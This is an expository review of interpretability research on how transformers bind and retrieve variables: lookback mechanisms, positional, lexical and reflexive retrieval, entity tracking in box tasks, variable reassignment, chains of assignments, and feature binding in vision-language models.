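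Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps had earlier proposed a "neural blackboard". In their design, the neurons for a word stay where they are, and gates temporarily connect them to neurons for positions in a sentence, without copying the word. For "cats chase dogs", one set of gates links "cats" to the subject position of "chase", and another links "dogs" to the object position. A question about who chases the dogs sends activity through the open gates until it reaches the neurons for "cats".

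Both proposals imply that a network locates an item before retrieving it, so for a while it should have the location of the answer but not the answer. An experimenter can test this in a transformer by copying a vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another. If the vector contains the answer, the model should output the answer from the first text. If it contains a location, the model should output whatever is at that location in the second text.

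### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, ran this test on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. In a shortened version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. If a question asks about a container the character knows nothing about, the right answer is "unknown".

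The researchers hypothesised that the models use what they call lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of identifying information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some content, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. At the later token, attention turns the pointer into a query, matches it with the key made from the address, and fetches the payload. For the question about Carla, the steps are as follows.

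1. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, so Carla is the second character and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". These form an address, and the payload beside them is the ID "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their IDs reach the last token as a pointer.
4. Attention matches this pointer to the address and fetches "second drink".
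5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. Attention matches it to the same ID at the token "coffee" and fetches the word.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model uses this roundabout method because it processes a story before the questions appear. It can therefore be useful for the model to store addresses beside content that it may need later.

To test the last step, they used a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the answer is "tea". They copied the vector at the last token from this story into the original one, one layer at a time. In Llama 3 70B, copying after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the vector contained the drink itself. Copying between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original. This is the answer to expect if the vector contained a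 pointer to the first drink. If it had contained Carla's name, the model would still have answered "coffee".

A location therefore reached the last token well before the word did, as theories of indirection predict. The result matches only the order of events in those theories, not any circuit in the brain.

To test the address separately, the researchers reversed the order of the original story's two sentences and copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed version to the same words in the original. This kept the words the same but changed their addresses and ordering IDs. Between layers 33 and 38, copying the vectors switched the model's answer from coffee to beer.

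Changing the IDs at the characters and containers, where the copies come from, had no such effect by itself. The hypothesis implies this, because the address and the pointer then change together and still match. When the researchers also kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the answer switched to the other drink.

Other stories stated, for example, that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which should change his belief about the cup's contents from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers copied vectors from a story with this statement into one where Bob could not observe Carla. Copying the statement's vectors worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither worked alone, but copying both did. Copying only a pointer or only its address would produce this gap. There is less evidence about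 what the model retrieves in this case, although the identity of the observed character would fit.

All these experiments used stories with two characters and questions that the model answered correctly. With only two places to point to, even an imprecise pointer would usually lead to the right one.

### Three ways to find the same item

Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested longer lists, of up to 20 groups of items, in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They found that the models retrieved answers in three ways, only one of which relied on position.

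- Positional retrieval looks for the item in a given place, such as the second group.
- Lexical retrieval looks for the item that belongs with a given word, such as whatever goes with Ann.
- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the answer's own token supplied earlier.

In ordinary text all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of texts like this one.

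| Text | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Altered | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They ran the model on the altered text and copied the vector at its last token into the run on the original text, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector points to the second group, the model should answer "jam". If it points to whatever goes with Ann, the answer should be "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. If it points to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the vector doesn't matter, the model should still answer "tea".

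An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied vector may already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed "pie" in the altered text to "cod", a word missing from the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the layer in question, but it did when they copied it one layer later. This shows that the model could give an answer missing from the original text, so the earlier vector must have contained a pointer with no target in that text.

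In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers from the model Gemma 2 2B. Lexical and reflexive retrieval accounted for many of the others, and most of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that position pointed to.

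The 20 per cent is how often the model gave the answer indicated by position when the experiment made the three kinds of retrieval indicate different answers. It doesn't mean that the model usually gets the middle of a list wrong. When the researchers made position and one of the other two indicate the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer.

Nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and two did all ten tasks. In the Qwen family, position became more effective as the models got larger.

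Training also seems to affect how much models rely on position versus content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applies the same intervention to models trained only on text and to others also trained on images. The text-only models relied mainly on position, and the image-trained ones mainly on content. According to the paper, counting to a given position tends to fail in contexts longer than those in training.

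### Why the first word in a pair needs another route

Lexical retrieval doesn't work for every question, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so the model can store Tim's name at "tea" as an address. When asked what Tim loves, the model can then use that address to retrieve "tea" directly.

To answer the reverse question, who loves tea, the model must find "Tim". But "Tim" comes before "tea", so its vector can't contain anything about tea, and a query for the person who goes with tea would find no match there. Retrieving by position avoids this problem, because the model can mark Tim as the fourth person without knowing what comes next. Reflexive retrieval is a second solution.

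1. While the model reads "tea", it copies a pointer to Tim from the earlier token.
2. When "tea" appears again in the question, attention finds the first "tea" and collects the pointer.
3. The pointer moves to the last token, where attention follows it to "Tim".

The results followed this logic in tasks with three items per group. Questions about the first item relied on reflexive retrieval, questions about the last item mainly on lexical retrieval, and questions about the middle item on both.

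The researchers also checked the second step of the reflexive route by blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B. When the answer was the first item in its group, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and to the token after it. Doing this at layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When lexical retrieval was available, the model was still right 90 per cent of the time after they stopped the word in the question from attending to any item at any layer. Lexical retrieval doesn't depend on this step because it needs only the word in the question.

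The word in the question has to receive its pointer before the last token can use it, so reflexive information should also act earlier. It affected the answer from the items' own tokens at layers 6 to 12, compared with layers 12 to 19 for the other two kinds.

Every token in a bidirectional model can attend to the whole text, so these models have no such restriction. If this explanation is right, they should need reflexive pointers less, which would be worth testing.

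### A formula for mixing them

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's answers from the groups to which the three kinds of retrieval pointed. Call these groups P for positional, L for lexical and R for reflexive. The predicted score of group i is the sum of three terms:

- a bell curve centred on P, which gives some support to nearby groups as well
- a bonus if i is L
- a bonus if i is R.

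The width of the bell curve depends on P, and the two bonuses depend on where L and R are in the list. The researchers fitted these quantities to interventions on Gemma 2 2B in the task about musicians. They used all 8,000 combinations of P, L and R among 20 groups and averaged the results of 150 interventions for each.

They measured how similar the predicted probabilities were to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

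| Version of the formula | First item is the answer | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, with no spread to nearby groups | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

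The 95 per cent agreement that the researchers report is the average of the first row. They averaged 150 interventions for each combination, so this figure measures how well the formula predicts the typical outcome, not the share of individual answers it gets right.

In the table, removing the lexical term barely lowers the score when the answer is the first item, and removing the reflexive term barely lowers it when the answer is the last, as the direction of attention would suggest. Exact position alone scores worse than assigning equal probabilities, because it gives one group a high probability and is often wrong. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position lowered the score to about 0.85, so the blur in position is part of what the model does. The full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for Qwen2.5 7B on two tasks.

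### Choosing an option before its letter

A multiple-choice question requires two retrievals, because the model has to decide which option is right and then find its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when each happens in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They used school science questions with four options and trained linear probes to identify the winning option from the models' activations.

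In the middle layers, the probes could already identify the winner right after the last option. To test whether they were detecting its letter or its place in the list, the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. Right after the last option, the probes still identified the winner's place but not its new letter. Near the point where the model had to answer, they identified the letter but no longer the place.

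This looks like another case of a location arriving before content, but the early signal may be a copy that the model doesn't use. Changing the information about the winner right after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, while the same kind of change at the opening bracket just before the letter had a large effect.

A different signal, at the end of each option, did affect the answer. It encodes whether that option is correct. Swapping this signal between the right option and a wrong one produced 75 to 87 per cent of the full change in the model's score for the letter in Llama, and 38 to 45 per cent in Qwen. Perhaps the model marks each option as it reads it and uses these marks at the end to retrieve the right letter.

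That would also fit the experiment by Feng and Steinhardt in which the end of each option already contained its letter. Each letter could be available at its option from the start, and the chosen option's letter could reach the last token only when the model needs it.

### Errors in long lists

Different theories of binding predict different errors as a list grows.

| Theory | Effect of a longer list | Most likely wrong answer |
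|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of slots | Little effect up to the limit, then failure | Depends on which items have no slot |
| Evenly spaced phases in a cycle | More confusion as phases get closer | A neighbour, with first and last also neighbours |
| Crosstalk between unrelated roles | Gradual decline for every item | Any other item in the list |
| Crosstalk between overlapping roles | Gradual decline | An item with a similar role |

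Positional retrieval fits the last row best. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the list from 3 groups to 20, position gradually lost influence in the middle of the list, with no sudden failure at five or ten. When the model retrieved the wrong group, it was usually near the right one. The first and last groups were the easiest to tell apart from the rest, which is evidence against a cycle. Probes showed the same pattern in the activations, where the middle groups overlapped more as the list grew.

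The items' addresses overlap, so a query for the ninth group also partly matches the keys of the eighth and tenth. By the first equation, their values then enter the output too. The effect is similar to crosstalk, but it isn't strictly crosstalk, because the items have separate vectors and don't interfere with each other in storage.

This favours the ends of a list. Suppose the right group has the highest score, and the score falls by 1 with each step away from it. In the middle of a long list, the softmax gives the right group about 46 per cent of the weight and each neighbour about 17 per cent. At either end, the right group gets 63 per cent because it has neighbours on only one side. This explains part of the advantage, but the fitted bell curve was also narrower at the ends, so the model must represent those positions more distinctly too.

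Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. The results changed only slightly, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. But when padding brought the total to about 10,000 tokens, lexical retrieval became weaker and position had almost no effect in the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this could explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

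A limit on the number of bindings could still exist beyond 20 groups, or in tasks where position is the only guide. These experiments were easier for the models in that respect because no item appeared twice in a list. If Ann loves ale in the ninth group and pie in the twelfth, lexical retrieval finds both. The model must then use position to answer what Ann loved first, and position is least reliable in that part of the list. Its wrong answers should be the other thing Ann loves much more often than an item from a neighbouring group.

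## Changing a variable's value and following chains of variables

If Ann loves ale and also loves pie, both facts remain true. The case is harder when a later fact cancels an earlier one, as when a program runs x = 3 and then x = 5. The second line replaces the 3 in x's memory location with 5. A model that is good at storing pairs could still fail here, because it would have x paired with both 3 and 5 and nothing to show which pair is current.

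A transformer can't overwrite what it has computed at an earlier token. Attention reaches only backwards, so the vectors at "x = 3" are the same whether or not "x = 5" follows. The model can write the new value at a later token, but attention can still retrieve the old one.

### Updating a state or working it out later

Suppose a text begins with an apple in Box A, a book in Box B and a cup in Box C. It continues: "Move the apple from Box A to Box B. Move the book from Box B to Box C." One way to track the contents is to update a record of all the boxes after each sentence.

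| After | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening | apple | book | cup |
| The first move | nothing | book, apple | cup |
| The second move | nothing | apple | cup, book |

The other way is to do nothing until a question appears. When asked about Box B, the model collects every statement about that box: the book starts there, the apple moves in and the book moves out. Counting each start or arrival as +1 and each departure as −1 gives 0 for the book and 1 for the apple. Because the text names each object, the order of the moves doesn't affect the sum, so attention could collect all the statements at once.

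The two methods predict different experimental results.

| Experiment | Updating a stored state | Working it out when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the vectors after the last move | The probe finds the current box of every object | The probe finds which objects the text mentions, but not their current boxes |
| Probe the vector where the answer begins | The probe may find the contents of every box | The probe finds the contents of the box in the question |
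| Copy in the vector at the last full stop from a text with different moves | Answers about all the affected boxes change | Answers change little, because they depend on the earlier sentences |

### Seven boxes and a question

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced a test of this kind in 2023. Each text gives the contents of seven boxes and then between one and twelve operations that change them (*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, 2024). According to Drożdż and Heilbron (*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, 2026), text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed the test, and GPT-3.5, which had also trained on code, was the first to show some success.

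Drożdż and Heilbron used short stories and found that a model with only 410 million parameters matched human accuracy. But they asked where an object ended up, not what a box contained. A model can often answer their question by finding the last place the story links to the object, without working out what has been taken out of a box.

In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and others traced the attention heads that answer a question about a box when nothing has moved. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, summarise the circuit as four groups of heads, which work in this order:

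1. At the box's label in the description, heads collect the object's place in the order of mention.
2. At the label in the question, heads attend to the earlier label and fetch that place.
3. At the last token, heads fetch the place from the label in the question.
4. Later heads at the last token use it to attend to the object and copy the word.

Tang and colleagues then added operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. They studied Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and they mostly answer no to the question in their title.

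The researchers trained linear probes on the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama, probes for each object's location were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12 per cent. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50, but this overstates their performance because most objects are not in the box. They identified 63 per cent of the objects in the box, and 57 per cent of their positive predictions were correct. At the box labels inside the operations, similar probes had almost the same accuracy but identified only 29 per cent of the objects, and only 13 per cent of their positive predictions were correct. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of a box only after the question. However, the researchers probed only the last layer at those labels, so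 they could have missed a state held in the middle layers.

Probe results suggest that the model combines the operations in parallel, rather than applying them one by one at the last token, with each layer updating the previous layer's result. If it applied them one by one, probes for the box's earlier contents should have peaked in earlier layers than probes for its final contents, but they didn't. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

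These models are not good at the task, so the result may not hold for a model that tracks boxes reliably, which might use another method. Without worked examples in the prompt, as in the probing experiments, Llama gave exactly the right contents for 26 to 56 per cent of the boxes, depending on how many operations affected the box. Two worked examples raised this to 91 per cent for one operation and 57 per cent for seven.

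### Removing an object from every box

The model processes a sentence that puts an object into a box much like one that describes the object as already there. Mostly different heads bind the object to the box in the two cases, but Tang and colleagues could swap the two groups of heads with little loss. Both circuits also passed on the object's place through the same part of the residual stream, as in the lookbacks described earlier.

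After "Remove the jar from Box 2", by contrast, the jar fell in CodeLlama's ranking of possible answers relative to other objects, even when the question was about another box. Probes detected a removal signal at both the word "jar" and the box's label. Erasing the signal at "jar" in the early layers brought the jar back into the answer, while erasing it at the label had no effect. The signal that affects the answer therefore encodes that the jar was removed, but not which box it was removed from.

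This shortcut does no harm in the original test, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 texts for each. The last two columns give the percentage of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object was never in that box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
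| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

The pills are the fairest test, because a reader might think the instruction about the hat is a mistake. In the first two situations, erasing the mark at a single layer restored the object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures, so the mark caused many of them. Erasing it helped in only 24 per cent of CodeLlama's failures with the peach that returns, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right. Llama, the larger model, scored almost perfectly there, so it must have some way of letting a later operation cancel an earlier one.

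### Swaps and the order of operations

The instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names no objects, so a model can't follow it by adding up each object's arrivals and departures. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* tests this case in four Gemma and Llama models, with a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a question about Box R.

The evidence again suggests that the model works out the answer late. Copying in the vector at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the box in the question, whereas copying in the vector just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went directly from its original sentence to the answer. The swap seems to redirect the pointer from R to S and leave the objects where they were. A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads was enough for 89 per cent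 accuracy, compared with 34 per cent for random sets of the same size.

One swap doesn't test whether a model can apply changes in order. If the apple, book and cup start in Boxes A, B and C, swapping the contents of A and B and then those of B and C moves the apple to C. Doing the swaps in the opposite order puts it in B.

Transformers can learn to handle such sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. Some learned a method resembling an associative scan, which repeatedly combines neighbouring operations, so that eight swaps become four operations, then two, then one. Others first ruled out some of the possible orders by working out whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models did not need this because the text named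 every object.

### Old values that compete with the new one

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found that models often return an old value when a variable is reassigned repeatedly. This task should be easier than swapping, because only the last assignment counts. In 331 of 333 errors by Qwen2.5 7B, the answer was an earlier value of the right variable. The model was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without reassignments.

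The softmax explains how this can happen. Suppose the current value's attention score is 2 higher than the score of each old value. With one old value, the current value gets 88 per cent of their combined attention weight. With eight it gets 48 per cent, and with 64 only 10 per cent. All the information is still present, but the old values together outweigh the current one. In this simplified case, attention would act like overwriting in a program if the score difference were so large that the number of old values stopped mattering.

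Several experiments support this explanation. When Qwen gave an old value, a probe at the answer position still assigned the current value an average probability of 85 per cent. Guo and colleagues then replaced the old values' keys with keys from a text in which the earlier lines assigned values to other variables. This closed about half of the gap in score between the failed and the successful run. On another set of questions, shifting attention from the old values to the current one raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 42 to 89 per cent. This method used a separate program to identify the current value, so the improvement shows that a better choice of value would fix most errors, but not that the model can make that choice itself.

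Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models in dialogues where a user sometimes changes a request. Both the old and the new value remained readable where the user had stated them, as a transformer's design would suggest. The design would also let a model gather the current values at the point where it acts, but the models didn't seem to do that. Just before a model wrote a database query, probes identified the exact value only 18 to 31 per cent of the time. Once the researchers supplied the name of the field to fill in, the figure rose to between 62 and 94 per cent. Naming the variable apparently triggers the retrieval, as we would expect if the models work out the answer on demand.

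### Following a chain of assignments

A variable's value can also be another variable. In the program k = 2, j = k, w = j, finding the value of w takes three steps, or hops. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 such programs. Each program had 16 assignments and a final question whose answer was one to four hops away. The programs also contained distractor chains, some of which branched off the correct chain, as b = j would in the example above. The network learned in three phases.

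| Training steps | Accuracy (per cent) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12 | Guesses a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56 | Often gives the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9 | Follows the chain |

The early shortcut works fairly well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Five more runs with different random starting values went through the same phases. A network trained without 10 per cent of the variable-number combinations did about as well as the original on tests that included them, so it had not simply memorised pairs.

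To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the altered program into the original. The number moved from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next in the chain, mostly in layers 6 to 9. One head in layer 8 handled both the second and third hops, which suggests a reusable operation. But in programs with four hops, this signal weakened after the second assignment, so the account of longer chains is incomplete.

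The network also kept its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the first layer often moved the number straight to the end of the program. Accuracy for these answers dropped sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, while answers on later lines remained reliable.

A probe for the values of all variables at the end of each line recovered only 31 per cent of the assigned values. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But the question comes last, so no earlier vector can depend on it. If the line j = k already contains the value 2 when the question is about w, it must also contain that value when the question is about something else. The network therefore seems to work out values as it reads, including those on distractor chains, and to store each one at its own line. The probe failed because it was used to read all the values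 from one place. The network's method is closer to updating a stored state than anything Tang and colleagues found, probably because training rewarded nothing else.

### Why binding comes late in training

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, attribute the long wait before the last phase to frequent, local patterns, such as equals signs and semicolons, that dominate early learning. If attention has settled on such a token with a score 5 higher than the right variable's, the variable gets less than 1 per cent of the weight. The training signal that could raise its score shrinks in proportion, so the network is slow to learn that the variable matters.

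In a small transformer, blocking the learning signal from punctuation and keywords made binding emerge sooner, and adding noise to the signal from variables delayed it. This is good evidence that the two signals compete in that network, although all the reported runs started from the same random seed.

Zhao and Du also report a subspace for variable identity in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They recorded activations wherever a variable named a to z appeared in 1,000 random programs. They trained a probe to identify the variable, kept the 30 dimensions it relied on most and plotted them in two dimensions. The points formed a separate cluster for each variable. Zhao and Du interpret these clusters as abstract variable types that don't depend on surface syntax.

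The clusters show much less than that, because each activation came from the token that spells the variable's name, and a vector that encoded only the letter would produce the same clusters. The researchers also chose the dimensions for separating the letters, and they didn't test whether changing activations in this subspace changed the model's answer. A better test would use the same letter for different variables, for instance in two functions, and check whether the two variables form separate clusters.

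Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence from their smaller network. They found that the vector at the right-hand side of an assignment encodes the name of the variable on the left, even though the token there doesn't supply it. They also found a separate subspace for the number. Swapping only the name subspace changed the answer as predicted in 87 per cent of cases, and swapping only the number subspace did so in 92 per cent.

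### Whether these are variables

A symbol system can change a variable's value without erasing the old one. For example, a bank can keep every transaction and calculate a balance when a customer asks, and the account is still a variable whose value changes. The system must apply each change to the right account, in the right order, whatever the amounts are.

By this standard, Wu and colleagues' network has something close to variables, since it keeps names and values separate and follows chains with new combinations. Its shortcut for the first line is an exception, because no symbolic program would find a value less reliably when it is on line 1. The task also tests following references rather than overwriting values, and each variable in the example programs gets a value only once.

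The pretrained models do worse. CodeLlama attaches its removal mark to the pill in general rather than to the pill in Box 0, which is itself a binding error. When old values outweigh a new one, the model has the right variable but applies the order of the changes only weakly. The earlier edits to code variables in GPT-OSS show that an experimenter can replace a value, but they don't show that later text reliably does so. The models also behave less like a symbol system as changes accumulate.

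### How depth limits a chain

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if each hop takes one layer, it cannot follow a chain with more hops than layers in a single pass. A network could follow longer chains by doubling the number of hops covered with each layer. One layer links every line to the line it refers to, the next copies the result from that linked line, and so on, so that four layers cover 16 hops. The associative scan saves layers in the same way.

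Wu and colleagues report high accuracy on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not near the top of the program, although the training chains had at most four. It isn't clear how the network does this, since following one hop per layer from layer 6 onwards would not be enough. Long chains may also be easier than their length suggests, because if the test programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 left only three lines for distractors and so at most three wrong numbers.

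The difficulty of tracking a variable depends on the kind of change as well as the number of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks state-tracking problems by difficulty and places rearrangements of five objects in the hardest class. It concludes that many tasks involving real source code need more state tracking than current language models can represent or have learned.

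Writing out intermediate steps eases the limit on depth, because each written value becomes a token that the next pass can read. But every step adds another chance to retrieve the wrong value. If each of 2,048 steps had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 13 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues gave two reasoning models warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked for the current contents of one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and the length limit cut off nine of its other 22 responses. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents.

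## Binding features to objects in images

Text reaches a transformer already divided into words, so a name and a country each have their own token, but an image doesn't come divided into objects. A model has to work out which parts of the image form one object and which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists studied how people do this long before anyone tested it in transformers.

### Attention as glue

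Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. To combine the features, people have to attend to one location at a time, and the features at that location are joined into one object. Without attention, features can combine wrongly into an "illusory conjunction", such as a red circle in a scene that contains only a red square and a blue circle. Expectations make some of these errors less likely, so even people who are attending elsewhere are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky.

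To test the theory, Treisman and Gelade had six people search cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. In one condition, the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. In the other, it was any blue letter or any S among the same distractors. People could find the blue letter or the S by a single feature, but to find the green T they had to check which colour went with which shape.

The time to find the green T rose linearly with the number of letters, as if people took about 60 milliseconds to check each one. The line was 0.43 times as steep when the target was present as when it was absent. This ratio should be about half if people check letters one by one and stop at the target, because on average they would find it about halfway through. When the target was a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

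Pashler (1987) disputed that people check items one at a time. In smaller displays, search times rose almost equally fast with and without a target as items were added, and a second copy of the target made people quicker. He proposed that people move from one large clump of items to the next and check the items within each clump in parallel. Treisman (1982), in *Perceptual Grouping and Attention in Visual Search for Features and for Objects*, had already made an exception to one-at-a-time checking for items that people group before attending to them.

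Treisman and Schmidt tested for illusory conjunctions in 1982. They showed people coloured letters along with digits that kept them from attending to each letter in turn. According to *Illusory conjunctions*, people under this load combined features of different letters more often than they reported a feature that was not there, but they did not do so without the load. The comparison with absent features matters because people who were guessing would report those too.

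The main criticism, which *Illusory conjunctions* set out to test, is that the two conditions differed not only in attention but also in how long the display lasted, how certain people were of where to look, and how soon they reported what they saw. People who report late may have seen the right combination and then forgotten it, and Treisman and Gelade expected memory to lose track of which features belonged together. The errors are real, but these experiments don't establish that inattention causes them.

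Features also don't seem to recombine entirely freely. Later experiments found more errors between items that were close together, which Treisman and Schmidt had not found. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* used objects with a different colour for each part, such as a bull's-eye, to trace each wrong colour to its source. It concluded that people bind features in a hierarchy of parts and objects instead of sampling them independently.

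Whatever role attention plays, the theory predicts that any network that reuses the same codes for different objects will make more errors as more objects share features with the target. Suppose a display contains red Ls and green Ts. The codes for red, green, L and T are already active, so adding a green L activates nothing new. The errors should disappear if the network receives the objects one at a time, and a network with a separate unit for every combination of features should not make them at all.

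### Slots that compete for an image

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber argued in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that ordinary networks cannot bind information flexibly, and that this limits how well they generalise. In their view, a network needs a way to separate its input into objects and keep them apart. One option is to use oscillating units. A more common one is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020.

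1. The network starts with a few vectors, called slots. Their starting values are random, so no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object.
2. It compares every part of the image with every slot and applies a softmax across the slots. If one part scores 3 with the first slot and 1 with the second, they receive 88 and 12 per cent of it.
3. Each slot takes a weighted average of the parts it has won and uses this to update itself.
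4. The network repeats the comparison and the update a few times.

In ordinary attention, the weights for each query add up to 1 across the image, so two queries can both attend fully to the same spot. Slot attention instead makes the weights for each spot add up to 1 across the slots, so the more one slot attends to a spot, the less the others can. After a few rounds, one slot may contain the red square and another the blue circle. Colour and shape can then be added together within each slot without mixing up the two objects' features.

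If networks need such a device, a standard image transformer should lack reliable information about which parts belong to the same object, and it should mix up the features of different objects.

### Interference in vision-language models

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) supports the second of these predictions. It tested four models that answer questions about images: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four were perfect at detecting a green circle among up to 50 red ones. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were about 90 per cent accurate with five objects and much worse with more.

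Attention in a transformer could produce this pattern, because many partial matches can together outweigh the target, in the same way that old values of a variable can outweigh the current one. Suppose a query for "green" and "L" scores 8 for a green L and 4 for a letter with only one of the two features. With 50 distractors, half of them green and half of them Ls, the target gets 52 per cent of the weight, and the output contains each feature at a strength of 0.76. Without the target, the output still contains each feature at a strength of 0.5, so it looks like a fainter green L. In the search for a green circle among red ones, by contrast, the output contains green only if the target is present.

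Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They counted feature triplets, sets of three objects such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. Two share a colour and two share a shape, so a model might wrongly report a yellow X. Errors increased with the number of triplets. However, the error score was the number of changes needed to correct the description, so it also counted objects the model left out. Scenes with different numbers of triplets also differed in how varied their colours and shapes were.

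In counting tasks, variety among the objects seems to matter in itself. Accuracy was high for up to five objects and fell sharply from six, as we would expect from a fixed number of slots. But accuracy was highest when all objects had different colours and shapes, and lowest when all were identical, which a limit on slots alone wouldn't explain. Illusory conjunctions don't explain it either, because swapping features between identical objects changes nothing. The models must have had trouble keeping track of which object was which.

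GPT-4v's accuracy at naming all the features of pairs of objects rose from 85 to 100 per cent when the two objects appeared in separate images. This fits the prediction that errors disappear when objects are presented separately. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 100 per cent either way.

These models are now old, and newer ones do simple versions of such tasks without error. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL always gave the correct colours of neighbouring squares and shapes. It was shown only three at a time, which is a much easier test than fifty.

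In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined a model from the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL. Its representations of single objects were similar if the objects shared a colour or a shape, as we would expect from reusable codes. The representations correlated at 0.93 with an idealised reusable code, and at 0.63 with a code that represents every combination of features in an unrelated way. When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

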